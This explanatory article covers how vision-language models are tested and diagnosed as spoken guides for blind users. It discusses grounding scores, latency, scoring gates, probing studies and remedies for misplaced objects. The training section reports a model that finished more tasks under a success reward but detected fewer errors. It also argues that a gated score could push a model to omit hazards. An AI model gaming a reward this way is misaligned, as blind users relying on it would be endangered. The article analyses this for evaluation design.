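Muse Glimmer and GPT-6 Astra finished almost the same share of dishes, but Muse Glimmer failed on grounding in about 71% of the responses where grounding applied, compared with about 20% for Astra. Muse Glimmer also did worse on the other four dimensions. The comparison therefore shows that counting only finished dishes can miss poor guidance, but it doesn't show that guidance can get facts wrong and still be good in other ways.

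Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are a better example. Opus gave more relevant responses and more usable steps, and the people it guided finished more dishes, but its grounding score was 14 points lower. A response can also be well grounded but unhelpful, because one that makes few specific claims has few to get wrong. In the phone tasks, StreamingVLM scored 89.8% on grounding but 9.6% on relevance, and nobody it guided finished a task.

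Across all 17 models in the kitchen, however, the published grounding scores have a correlation of about 0.72 with the average of the other four dimensions. Models that are better at grounding are usually better at the rest, so a single score can separate strong models from weak ones, but it is less useful for choosing among the strongest. Of the five leading general-purpose models, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest grounding score and the lowest average on the other dimensions.

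The simulated people help explain why false statements lowered Muse Glimmer's success rate so little. They receive a description of the true state of the kitchen, so they can reject a false claim, and the skilled ones can plan the dish themselves. Someone who can't see the kitchen has neither advantage. A test of guidance for blind users would need a simulated person who knows only what a blind user could learn by touch, sound or from the assistant.

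Success also depends on which model plays the person. When Zheng, Ma and colleagues tested Gemini 3.7 Flash as the assistant on the same 90 episodes, it succeeded 28.9% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the person and 2.2% with Qwen3.8-27B. They suggest that smaller models have trouble following the role's complex instructions.

### When a true answer arrives too late

In the main results, the person hears the model's response after a fixed delay of about 2.4 seconds in the kitchen and apartment tests, and with no delay in the phone tests. Zheng, Ma and colleagues repeated the kitchen and apartment tests with each model's real response time. The person kept working while the model prepared its answer, so a statement that was true when the model started could be false by the time the person heard it.

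| Model in the kitchen | Average response time | Grounding, fixed delay | Grounding, real delay | Success, fixed delay | Success, real delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.4 s | 69.3% | 52.3% | 57.1% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.5 s | 70.2% | 65.3% | 60.9% | 33.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.6 s | 80.5% | 74.0% | 40.2% | 28.4% |
| Muse Glimmer | 1.5 s | 28.9% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 42.7% |

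With real delays, Muse Glimmer had the highest success rate in the kitchen even though its responses were still mostly ungrounded. It also prevented 45.5% of the planned errors, compared with 36.8% for Astra. Part of Opus's disadvantage may come from the service the researchers used to access it, because its response time includes network and queuing delays.

Spoken directions can also become outdated if the user moves while waiting for them. For live guidance, the tester should check each claim against the scene at the moment the user hears it. A second check against the image the model saw would show whether the model misread the image or answered too slowly.

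### Do people prefer the better-scoring assistant?

To compare their quality score with people's preferences, Zheng, Ma and colleagues had 45 people play the cooking game on their own computers. Each person played three rounds with three anonymous assistants and ranked the assistants after each round. In 78.5% of comparisons between two assistants, the person preferred the one with the higher quality score.

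That figure is consistent with 106 of 135 comparisons. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, or somewhat more because each person contributed several comparisons. Guessing would be right half the time, so the score clearly measures something players care about. But the players could see the kitchen and notice when an assistant was wrong. Blind users who had to rely on its answers might rank the same assistants differently.

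The players also spoke far less often than the simulated people, and they replied to 2% of the assistants' remarks within ten time steps, compared with 79% in the simulation. Six of the seven assistants were older models that don't appear in the main results, and the study covered only cooking.

Finally, any response that fails on grounding already scores zero in this comparison. The researchers don't report how well a score without that rule would have agreed with the players, so we can't tell from the study whether the rule helped.

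### Training for success

A training experiment shows how one measure can improve while another gets worse. Zheng, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 120 of the cooking scenarios with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that has the model attempt the same scenario several times and reinforces the attempts that score above their average. Most of the reward was for finishing in time, with a bonus for preventing an error and small penalties for false alarms and long conversations. Nothing in the reward directly favored true statements.

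The table shows the results on the other 30 scenarios after 12 rounds of updates.

| Model playing the person | Task success | Errors detected | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 33.3% → 42.2% | 49.0% → 34.9% | 29.6% → 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% → 67.8% | 43.0% → 28.7% | 24.3% → 30.2% |

The model finished more dishes but detected fewer errors. The researchers suggest that the reward made it raise alarms more selectively, and with Gemini 3.8 Flash its false alarms did fall from 517 to 391. But someone who relied on it to point out raw food would have been worse off.

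The gains are also uncertain. The 30 scenarios shared recipes and kitchen layouts with the training set, and the quality scores in the first row come from only nine of the 90 episodes at each stage. In a similar experiment with phone tasks, the quality score on new tasks fell from 36.4% to 31.4%, and success also fell slightly.

### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose a judge marks the eleven o'clock answer on the five dimensions of IVG-Bench and fails it only on grounding. A strict judge might also fail it on actionable guidance, because following it doesn't lead to the kettle. The table compares this answer with two others. One gives the correct directions but calls the white counter grey. The other is "You are standing in a kitchen", which passes on grounding and conciseness and fails on the rest.

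| Answer | Average | Weighted by harm | Gate | Separate reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle at eleven o'clock | 80% | 50% | 0% | Grounding: dangerous error. Other dimensions: 4 of 4 |
| Right directions, wrong counter colour | 80% | 95% | 0% | Grounding: harmless error. Other dimensions: 4 of 4 |
| "You are standing in a kitchen" | 40% | 63% | 40% | Grounding: no error. Other dimensions: 1 of 4 |

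Averaging gives a dangerous error the same weight as a harmless one. It can also rank an answer that sends the user towards a lit hob far above one that is merely unhelpful.

The harm-weighted score counts grounding four times as much as each other dimension. An answer with the wrong direction loses all its grounding credit, and one with the wrong colour loses a tenth of it. The three answers then get different scores, but their order depends on the weights. If grounding counts w times as much as each other dimension, the dangerous eleven o'clock answer scores 4 / (w + 4) and the useless one scores (w + 1) / (w + 4). The useless answer scores higher only if w > 3. With w = 2, the dangerous answer scores 67% and the useless one 50%.

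The tester should therefore set the weights before seeing any results. One way is to give each row of the answer key a harm level, based on what could happen if the user believed a false statement about that object. A wrong position for the hob or the stool could injure someone, a wrong position for the kettle could waste time or lead the user to the hob, and a wrong position for the curtains would hardly matter. Blind people should help set these levels, since sighted testers may misjudge which mistakes a person can safely discover by touch.

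IVG-Bench uses factual grounding as a gate. Each judge's score for a response is

g × (dimensions passed / dimensions that apply)

where g is 0 if the response fails on factual grounding and 1 otherwise. The final score is the average of the two judges' scores. If one judge catches the misplaced kettle and the other passes the answer on everything, it gets (0 + 100) / 2 = 50%, so a disagreement between judges softens the gate.

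Gates can change how models rank. The table compares the gated kitchen scores with a plain average of each model's five published percentages. That average only approximates the score without the gate, because some dimensions don't apply to every response.

| Model | Plain average | With the gate | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.3% | 76.0% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3% | 66.0% | 57.1% |
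| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77.9% | 73.4% | 46.4% |
| Muse Glimmer | 39.1% | 21.6% | 40.7% |
| StreamingVLM | 28.6% | 27.2% | 5.3% |

The gate moves Gemini 3.8 Flash above Opus, which is reasonable if false statements are the main concern. It also moves StreamingVLM above Muse Glimmer, even though the people StreamingVLM guided finished about one dish in 20.

### The case against gates

The main objection to gates is that a trivial error can cancel the credit for a useful answer. The answer with the wrong counter colour would get the user safely to the kettle, yet it scores the same as one that leads to the hob and worse than one that says nothing useful. Gates also penalise detail, because every extra claim is another chance to fail. A developer who trained a model on such a score could raise the score by making the model say less, and the model might then stop mentioning the stool. Gates can also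 hide progress, because a model that goes from five false claims per answer to one still scores zero.

Someone who hears four true statements and one false one can't disregard the false one, because they don't know which it is. A clear, confident answer makes them more likely to act on all five. Brevity and relevance don't make up for a direction that could burn the user, but averaging the scores counts them as if they do.

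This reply justifies a gate for dangerous errors, but not for every error. The tester can limit the gate to claims rated high-harm in the answer key, such as the way past the stool and the position of the hob. PerceptionRubrics similarly restricts its gate to prominent facts about the image. The gate should also fail answers that omit a required hazard, or a model could pass by not mentioning the hob. The wrong counter colour would then lower the score slightly, and the eleven o'clock answer would still score zero.

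Even a well-designed gate produces a single score, and a low score could mean that the model invents hazards, misplaces them or gives vague advice. Reporting the measures separately shows which of these problems occurred. For guidance, the tester can report object precision and recall, position errors and the share of answers with a dangerous error, followed by usefulness ratings from blind people. If someone needs a single ranking, the tester can also report the gated score.

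Separate percentages for grounding and usefulness still don't show whether the same answers fail on both. Suppose two models each give 80 grounded answers and 80 useful ones out of 100. If the first model's 20 ungrounded answers are also the 20 that aren't useful, 80 of its answers are both grounded and useful. If none of the second model's answers fail on both, only 60 are grounded and useful. The tester should therefore also count the answers that pass on both.

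## Finding the cause of a failure

A position score can show that a model often puts the kettle on the wrong side, but to fix the problem, a developer needs to know why. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), a study of optical illusions, lists five possible reasons why models give the same answer after the picture changes, including low resolution and a strong language prior. The table shows how six faults could each make a model place the kettle at eleven o'clock when it is at one o'clock.

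| Cause | What goes wrong in the kitchen | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder doesn't record the detail | The kettle is too small for its vectors to show what it is | The answer is right when the tester enlarges that part of the photo |
| The model records the detail but doesn't use it | The position is in the model's internal state, but the answer doesn't follow it | A probe reads the correct side from the internal activations |
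| The model attaches a position to the wrong object | The kettle gets the position of the curtains, which hang at eleven o'clock | The answer changes when the tester takes the curtains down |
| The language prior wins | Kettles in the training data usually stood to the left of the hob | The model correctly places a plain wooden block that stands in the same spot |
| The model converts the viewpoint wrongly | It uses the cooker's left and right instead of the user's | The model is right about the camera's view and wrong about the view from elsewhere |
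| A long chain of reasoning drifts from the image | The reasoning starts with the kettle on the right and ends with it on the left | The model is right when it answers immediately |

Several faults can contribute to one wrong answer. If a kettle is small and blurry, for example, the model may rely more on what it learned about kettles in training.

### Tests from the outside

Most of these tests need no access to the model's internals. The tester can start with a question that tests only perception, such as "Is the kettle in the left or the right half of the picture?" If the model answers correctly but still wrongly directs the user to eleven o'clock, the fault is probably in a later step.

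If the model gets the simple question wrong, the next test is a zoomed crop. The kettle is 300 pixels wide in a photo 4,000 pixels wide. When software shrinks the photo to 896 pixels for Gemma 3, the kettle shrinks to 67 pixels, slightly wider than the square that one image vector covers. Cropping the photo to 2,400 pixels wide first raises that to 112 pixels, or two squares. The crop should keep the photo's original centre, because centring it on the kettle would make the kettle appear straight ahead. The tester should still ask only about left and right, since the crop puts the kettle closer to the edge and could change its clock direction.

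A crop also removes clutter, so a better answer doesn't prove that size was the problem. As a control, the tester can cover the same clutter without enlarging the kettle.

The tester can also supply the position in text: "The kettle is 2.8 metres ahead of you and 1.2 metres to your right. What is its clock direction?" If the model still answers eleven o'clock, it has a problem beyond reading the photo. In TableTest, Llama 3.2 completed far more sentences correctly from written descriptions than from images, so most of its errors came from reading the images.

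Written descriptions can introduce their own difficulties. In *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on rendered puzzles about mazes, fences, knots and similar structures, then replaced some of the pictures with symbolic descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's success rate rose from 13% to 47% on a puzzle about rearranging coloured blocks, but fell from 61% to 9% on a question about which sheep were inside a fence. A failure on the text version therefore doesn't prove that the model read the picture correctly, because the description may be hard to follow. Short sentences like the one about the kettle reduce that risk.

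### Does the encoder record the detail?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as an object's position, from a model's internal activations. If the probe predicts accurately on new images, the activations contain that information.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) used this approach to compare VLMs with their own vision encoders on six visual tasks, including judging depth and finding the same point in two images. Answers read directly from the encoder were often good, while the complete VLM often did little better than chance on multiple-choice questions about the same images.

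Fu and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that visual information degrades on its way through the language model, but probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder. The second was that the models misunderstood the prompts, but adding up to ten trained vectors to the prompt helped only a little. The third was that the language model doesn't use the information it receives. When they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, fine-tuning the language model helped most. That supports the third explanation, though a language model usually has far more parameters to adjust than a connector, which may account for part of the difference.

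However, the language model loses some of the visual detail. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that visual information in LLaVA-OneVision-7B increases over the first layers of the language model and later drops. On three of six probing tasks, the language model's image representations did worse than those of the image encoder before it was trained as part of a VLM. All three tasks involved separating objects or regions from their surroundings. This matters more for gripping a kettle's handle than for saying which side the kettle is on.

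Layout also takes longer to learn than content. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, measured a model's loss on the text that accompanies an image under three conditions: with the real image, with its patches shuffled, and with a uniform image. The differences separate two kinds of information:

global information = loss with uniform image − loss with shuffled patches

layout information = loss with shuffled patches − loss with real image

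In one set of encoder-free models, global information was present after the first billion training tokens. Layout information started near zero and grew slowly during training, and on five of six types of image it did not increase with model size. Models trained with a larger batch reached the same loss with less layout information, so two models with equal losses can differ in how well they represent where objects are. Larger public models without encoders, such as Gemma 4 12B, do acquire layout information.

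### Where the position is stored

A probe can find a position that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers copy activations from one run into another and check whether the answer changes.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* used images of three coloured squares in a row. The model had to name the colour of the square to the left or right of another. The researchers swapped the image vectors of the left and right squares for vectors from a second image, chosen so that only the position information changed and the colours stayed the same. Swapping only the squares' vectors did not reliably change the answer. When the researchers also swapped the vectors for the strips of background above and below the squares, the model named the colour on the opposite side.

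The encoder had therefore spread information about each square's position over the background around it. S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, likewise found that the image tokens that most influence an answer often lie outside the object it concerns. If a tester wipes only the vectors that cover the kettle and the answer stays the same, the model may have got the position from the vectors that cover the wall behind it.

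The language model can also compute positions itself. *Dual Mechanisms* replaced each square's vectors with vectors from an image showing only that square, in the middle, and replaced the background vectors with those from an empty image. Accuracy fell a lot but stayed above chance, and the language model rebuilt the order of the squares in its middle layers.

They then looked at everyday photos where models had confused left and right or above and below. Using the directions their probes had learned, they amplified the position signal in every image vector. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, while amplifying random directions corrected 10% and 13%. The researchers chose the strength of the amplification separately for each question, which inflates these figures, but the gains persisted when they chose it on other data. For many of these errors, the image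 vectors contained the position signal, but it was too weak to determine the answer.

*Beyond Semantics* (2025) proposes a different weak point, the signal that marks each token's place in the language model's input sequence. This signal may have little effect on image tokens if their content outweighs it. To test this, the researchers shuffled the image tokens before passing them to the language model. Performance hardly changed, and they concluded that models treat an image as an unordered "bag of tokens".

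*Dual Mechanisms* suggests another reading, in which the encoder has already stored an object's position in the vectors, so shuffling them afterwards doesn't remove it. Ge, Li and Qiu do remove it by rearranging the patches of the image itself. Shuffling the image patches is therefore a better test of whether layout matters than shuffling the vectors.

### Attention to the image

A token takes in information from earlier tokens through attention, and the attention weights show how much it takes from each. *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured these weights in LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, as it answered questions about the relation between two objects. Image tokens made up about 90% of the input but received about 10% of the attention.

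When the researchers increased the model's attention to the whole image, accuracy did not improve. Where the model attended mattered more. The researchers compared each attention map with boxes around the relevant objects and used the overlap to predict whether the answer was right. At layer 17 the prediction had an AUROC of 0.95, meaning a randomly chosen correct answer had more overlap than a randomly chosen wrong one 95% of the time. At the first layer the AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing.

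A hard photo might cause both the misplaced attention and the errors, so this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. The researchers therefore sharpened the model's attention when it was confident and spread it out when it wasn't. Accuracy rose by up to 50 percentage points on some tests, so the distribution of attention was at least part of the cause in this model.

*Seeing but Not Believing* reports that the deeper layers of several major model families attend to the relevant part of the image even when the answer is wrong. An attention heat map centred on a kettle therefore doesn't show that the model used the kettle's position.

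### When the language prior wins

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined the internals of models that gave the usual count for unusual pictures. They used 197 pairs of images from Vo and colleagues, such as an ordinary ostrich and one with a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the altered ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for both images.

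The researchers trained a probe for each layer to read the count from the model's state at the last token of the prompt. In 49.8% of the cases where the 3B model gave the usual count, a reliable probe at some middle layer had assigned the true count a probability above 50%. For the 7B model, the share was 62.5%. In later layers, the usual count replaced the true one. In roughly half of these errors, then, the model seems to have represented the right count before giving the wrong answer. There is no such evidence for the rest.

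Even the first group is uncertain, because the altered birds all have three legs. A probe might predict "three" just by detecting that a bird was altered, even if the model's state doesn't encode the number of legs.

Zhou and colleagues also copied the last token's state from the altered image's run into the ordinary image's run, one layer at a time. Copying the state at a middle layer had almost no effect. At layer 27 of 36, the shift towards the altered count rose from 0.067 to 0.223 in log-odds, mostly during the attention step, and it reached 0.301 at the output. Copying the final state reproduces the altered image's output, so the full effect of the extra leg is 0.301, which multiplies the odds of the altered image's true count by only about 1.35.

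The weak effect of the middle layers is harder to interpret because the ordinary image's tokens stayed in place during the swap, and later layers could read the ordinary image from them again. The experiment shows where the answer forms, but not that the model discards the correct count it held earlier.

A tester without access to activations can use the wooden block from the table. Training data don't strongly associate a plain block with any particular place in a kitchen. If the model places the block correctly but the kettle wrongly when both have the same size, contrast and position, the likely cause is the model's prior about where kettles belong.

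### Converting the viewpoint

A model can read an image correctly but misjudge how the scene looks from another viewpoint. This may be why Qwen3-VL-4B scored below chance in *SpaceCast-Bench* on directions from an object's viewpoint. It may also be why GPT-5.4 placed objects more accurately in *Contextual Observer Grounding* once it received the speaker's view.

To test for this in the kitchen, the tester puts a chair where the hob is in the photo, facing the user, and asks for the kettle's position relative to the chair from the user's point of view. Without moving the kettle, the tester then turns the chair to face away, so that its left and right match the user's, and takes the photo again. A model that uses the chair's frame by mistake will be wrong in the first photo and right in the second. If the kettle is on the user's right, a model that always answers "left" will be wrong in both.

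To test without an image whether the model can convert left and right from the viewer's perspective to another person's, the tester can ask, "A chair faces you. The kettle is to its right as you see it. Which side is that for someone sitting in the chair?" A wrong answer can't come from the image encoder.

### Does long reasoning lose sight of the image?

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared such models with models that answer directly. On general visual benchmarks, the reasoning models were less accurate and hallucinated more. They also paid less attention to the image, and this attention fell further as the chain grew longer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) compared reasoning models with the models they were built from and also found that attention shifted from the image to the text.

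Some of that decline occurs because the text gets longer. Suppose an image has 256 tokens and the question has 44. If the model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the image would get 85% of it at first and 20% after 1,000 tokens of reasoning. By then, the reasoning may also include the details the model needed from the image. A falling share of attention is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost information about the kettle.

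*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) disputes the attention explanation and names "divergent thinking" as a key cause. On that view, hallucinations start where the reasoning moves from the image to associations, and they don't necessarily increase steadily as the reasoning gets longer.

Reasoning can also help. *EGM* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to reason about which object a description refers to before drawing a box around it. InternVL-3-8B averaged 90.7% with its reasoning and 87.7% when the output format prevented it. For Qwen3-VL-4B the difference was only 0.3 points. Preventing a model from reasoning after training it to do so may itself cause errors, but these results don't fit a general rule that more reasoning means worse grounding. In *Dual Mechanisms*, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen2-VL-2B's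 accuracy on spatial questions and lowered Gemma-3-4B's.

To check a particular model for drift, the tester can ask for an answer immediately, then again after different amounts of reasoning. Drift is likely if the early answers are right and the later ones wrong. The tester should also find the first false statement in the chain. *Seeing Through the Chain* found that when a chain contained no invented content, the answer almost always contained none either. If the first sentence of the chain already wrongly puts the kettle on the left, the length of the chain didn't cause the error.

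### Sorting errors with a decision tree

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* automates a series of such tests. Its questions are about facts that aren't visible in the picture, such as where a moth is native to, so the model must recognise the subject and then recall a fact about it. The researchers tested four open models, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on 6,979 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, animals and plants.

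The procedure makes four decisions:

1. **Does the model recognise the subject?** It must say "yes" to the right name and "no" to three wrong names of the same type. Random answers would pass one time in 16.
2. **If not, is the image to blame?** The researchers gradually degraded images that the model had recognised, and kept the first version it no longer recognised as a visual-evidence failure. If a model failed on the original image, they recorded an unknown entity.
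3. **If it recognises the subject, is its answer right?** If so, the case counts as a success.
4. **If the answer is wrong, does naming the subject help?** A model might fail on "What year was this actor born?" but succeed when the question names Tom Cruise. The researchers call that an unrecallable fact. If naming him doesn't help, they record an unknown fact.

Unknown facts were usually the most common failure, making up 51–64% of cases for animals and plants and about 37% for the other subjects. Unknown entities made up 6–26%, depending on the model and dataset, and unrecallable facts made up 13–21%. No model succeeded on more than 35% of questions in either dataset, partly because the researchers removed every question that any of the models could answer without the image.

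The researchers then tried to predict each decision from the model's activations before it began its answer. They scored the predictions by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect predictor scores 100 and a random one scores about the percentage of positive cases, so the random score differs between decisions. The last column shows how much of the gap between the random score and 100 each predictor closed.

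| Decision | Best activations | PR-AUC | Random | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised or not | Last image token | 86.7 | 74.5 | 48% |
| Degraded image or unknown entity | Last image token | 97.0 | 31.4 | 96% |
| Right or wrong answer | Last eight prompt tokens | 62.7 | 29.6 | 47% |
| Unrecallable or unknown fact | Last eight prompt tokens | 53.5 | 49.8 | 7% |

The score of 97.0 is less impressive than it looks, because all the visual-evidence failures came from images that the researchers had blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded, while the unknown entities came from the original images. A predictor could do well by detecting blur. The researchers acknowledge that natural problems, such as a thumb over the lens or a kettle half hidden by a jug, may be much harder to recognise.

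The prompt's activations were better predictors of whether an answer would be right than the finished answer's probabilities and attention patterns, which reached 56.2. But the activations hardly distinguished a fact the model doesn't have from one it fails to recall. Failing to recall a fact is the closest parallel to recording a kettle's position but not using it, so a tester still has to ask the second question in that case.

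Finally, the researchers used the predictions to choose a remedy. GPT-5 repaired the image, named the subject, rewrote the question or supplied facts, and the original model answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. Much of that gain came from GPT-5 supplying the missing facts, so the gain doesn't prove the predictions were right.

A similar tree would work for the kettle. The tester checks whether the model recognises the kettle, then asks which half of the picture it is in, then its clock direction, and finally the same direction with the position given in text. The labels describe which tests a model passes and fails, but they don't prove that each error has a single cause.

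### Counting the causes by hand

For *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues labelled 910 failures by Gemini 3.1 Pro and InternVL3.5-241B. They sampled 35 failures per model from each of 13 puzzles. Eight of the puzzles require answering questions about a picture, and five require a series of actions.

| First error that explains the failure | Questions | Action puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable or missing answer | 33.8% | 12.9% |
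| Misunderstood task | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| Wrong visual fact | 47.5% | 22.0% |
| Wrong idea of which relations a change preserves | 1.4% | 0% |
| Wrong prediction of the state after an action | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| Impossible move | 0% | 14.9% |
| Poor choice of legal move | 0% | 25.4% |

Wrong visual facts have four subtypes: a wrong identity or attribute, a wrong location or relation, a missed or invented element, and a failure to match objects between images. The first three would cover a kettle mistaken for a jug, a kettle placed on the wrong side, and an omitted stool or invented toaster. Ge, Liu and colleagues count the four together, so their figures don't show how often models misplace objects. The share of failures explained by wrong visual facts varied widely between puzzles. It was 90% in a puzzle about connecting pipes, 64% when models counted holes in solid objects, and 53% in mazes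 and in questions about knots.

Wrong visual facts account for 59% of Gemini's failures on questions and 36% of InternVL's. But nearly half of InternVL's failures on questions had no usable answer, mostly because the response hit its length limit. Without unusable answers, the shares rise to 75% for Gemini and 67% for InternVL, so the two models are more alike than they first appear.

Each failure gets only one label, usually for the earliest error, and correcting that error may not be enough to produce the right answer. In the pipe puzzle, InternVL's first mistake was misreading the pipes, but it apparently couldn't have solved the puzzle even if it had read them correctly. It solved 1 of 60 boards from pictures and none from a symbolic description.

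In *EGM*, Zhan and colleagues investigated why InternVL-3-8B draws boxes in the wrong place. They gave three models its failed cases from RefCOCO, a set of photos with short descriptions of objects, and had each model choose a reason for each failure.

| Judge | Complex description and several similar objects | Ambiguous image | Small object | Error in the answer key | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
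| GPT-4 | 62.8% | 35.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 48.8% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.8% | 17.9% | 0.2% | 27.6% | 7.5% |

A typical example is "empty chair next to guy", where the model drew a box around a different chair. The judges agreed that such cases were the most common but agreed on little else. Gemini attributed more than a quarter of the failures to errors in the answer key and GPT-4 attributed almost none, so a tester should have people check a sample before relying on labels like these. Small objects hardly mattered here but may matter much more in a test with tiny targets, such as *GroundingME*.

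Zhan and colleagues conclude that small models fall behind because of weaker language understanding, not weaker vision. They point out that Qwen models of different sizes use the same encoder, and that larger InternVL models solved some of the cases with complex descriptions (29.9% for the 32B model and 42.6% for the 78B).

The argument has two gaps. The encoder checks and the failures come from different model families. The cases are also, by definition, ones the 8B model fails, so even an equally good model that makes different mistakes would solve some of them. Separately, the first category in the table combines a language problem with a visual one. A model may pick the wrong chair because it missed the word "empty" or because it didn't detect the person sitting there. A tester can separate these causes by asking about each chair, "Is anyone sitting in this chair?"

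### Perception or language?

Fu and colleagues identify the language model as the main bottleneck, while in *MindTopo* the largest class of errors on questions is wrong visual facts. These findings are compatible because *MindTopo* counts an error as perceptual whenever the response relies on a false visual fact, whether the encoder failed to record the kettle's position or the language model misread a good record of it. Fu and colleagues separate these two causes and find that the second accounts for most failures.

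The language model can neglect good visual information in one task but make up for poor visual information in another, which complicates the claim that it is the weak part. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues restricted the exchange of information between tokens in three VLMs built on CLIP encoders. They found that the encoders supply information the language model can read directly, and that the language model can make up for some of the encoders' weaknesses. Language models did something similar when they rebuilt the order of the coloured squares.

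The evidence suggests that open models often get positions wrong because they use visual information poorly. Probes find positions and counts that the models' answers contradict, and amplifying the position signal corrects many answers. Fine outlines and very small objects are exceptions, because the models may lack the information they need. These studies mostly cover models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025.

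Outside researchers can't run probes on the leading closed models of 2026, so they have to rely on behaviour. On *SpaceCast-Bench*, proprietary models improved a lot when given written 3D data, so extracting the layout from the pictures was still a large part of their difficulty. In *MindTopo*, GPT-6 Astra matches people on the easier flat mazes but stays far behind them at counting holes and at deciding which sheep a fence encloses. Across both difficulty levels, it scores 59.5% on questions and 49.8% on action puzzles, so choosing actions may also cause errors.

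None of these results shows whether the encoder or the language model causes the failure in a closed model, though the zoomed crop comes closest. If enlarging the kettle fixes the answer and removing the clutter doesn't, the original image probably gave the model too little detail. If neither helps but giving the position in writing does, the model has trouble turning what it receives from the image into a position, and only its developer can find out where in the model this happens.

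## Reducing failures and checking that the fix is real

A developer who knows why a model puts the kettle at eleven o'clock can choose a remedy for that cause.

| Cause | Remedy to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle is too small in the image | Send a larger image or a crop | The crop changes where things appear in the picture |
| The model records the position but doesn't use it | Train it on spatial questions | It learns the style of the questions and little else |
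| It gives the kettle another object's position | Run a separate object detector | The detector makes its own mistakes |
| The language prior wins | Train it to report that something isn't there | It declines questions it could have answered |
| It uses the wrong viewpoint | Calculate the direction from measured positions | The camera and the user may face different ways |
| Its reasoning drifts from the image | Have it locate the objects first | A wrong location misleads every later step |

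If the photo doesn't show what the user needs, none of these will help, and the model should decline or ask for another photo.

### Larger images and crops

Sending a larger image is sometimes enough, as the chair study showed. Some systems instead let the model choose which part of the image to enlarge. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026) names two, DeepEyes and Mini-o3, that repeatedly crop an image while answering a question.

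Suppose a model crops the kitchen photo to the 1,200 pixels around the kettle, from pixel 2,400 to pixel 3,600. When software shrinks the crop to 896 pixels, the kettle is 224 pixels wide instead of 67. But the kettle is now in the centre of the crop, so the software has to add the crop's starting point to the kettle's position (2,400 + 600 = 3,000) before it calculates the direction.

### Detectors and depth tools

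A VLM can also use other software to do the measuring. A detector finds the kettle, a depth model estimates how far away it is, and ordinary code calculates the direction. The VLM selects which tools to call and turns the result into advice.

Grange and Glantz (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, gave tools like these to Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, and tested it on *ReVSI* questions about scanned rooms. They scored each distance estimate by the fraction of ten error limits, from 50% down to 5%, that it met. For the kettle, an estimate of "four steps" is 8% off and would score 0.9, while "six steps" would score 0.3.

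| Method | Distance score | Direction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.46 | 25.9% |
| Tools with WildDet3D, the best detector | 0.74 | 73.4% |
| Tools with the correct boxes | 0.94 | 80.0% |

Chance on the direction questions was 29.3%, so the model was guessing without the tools and gave useful answers with them. The choice of detector was critical. Three weaker setups scored between 0.26 and 0.32 on distance, worse than with no tools, and one of them produced depths of up to 10,187 metres. Even with correct boxes, the model answered 23% of the direction questions without calling a tool.

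The gains may be smaller outside the test. Grange and Glantz used the correct boxes to choose the clearest frame for each object, and the dataset supplied the exact camera positions. The model without tools had to work from all 16 frames.

Larger models gain less consistently. *SpatialCLI* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools for locating and outlining objects and for estimating depth and orientation. The model's score on the paper's own benchmark rose from 48.8% to 72.9%. On MindCube, which tests reasoning across several views of a scene, its score rose only from 70.3% to 72.1%, and on one other task it fell from 56.4% to 49.5%.

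### Does learning to draw boxes reduce inventions?

A model that has to draw a box around each object it mentions might be less likely to invent objects. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite research on both sides. Earlier work, including the Shikra and Ferret papers, suggested that training on boxes reduces invented objects. In *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) present the main evidence against this and object that the earlier evidence came mostly from yes/no questions like POPE's.

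They built VLMs from three language models and trained each with and without two box tasks, keeping the rest of the training the same. One task was to match descriptions to boxes, and the other was to write captions with coordinates for each object. The models trained on both tasks did learn to locate objects, with 72–74% of their boxes on RefCOCO overlapping the correct box enough to count as a match. The table shows the share of object mentions that were invented in ordinary captions for Objects365, a set of photos outside the training data.

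| Language model | Without box training | With both box tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 12.4% | 12.6% |

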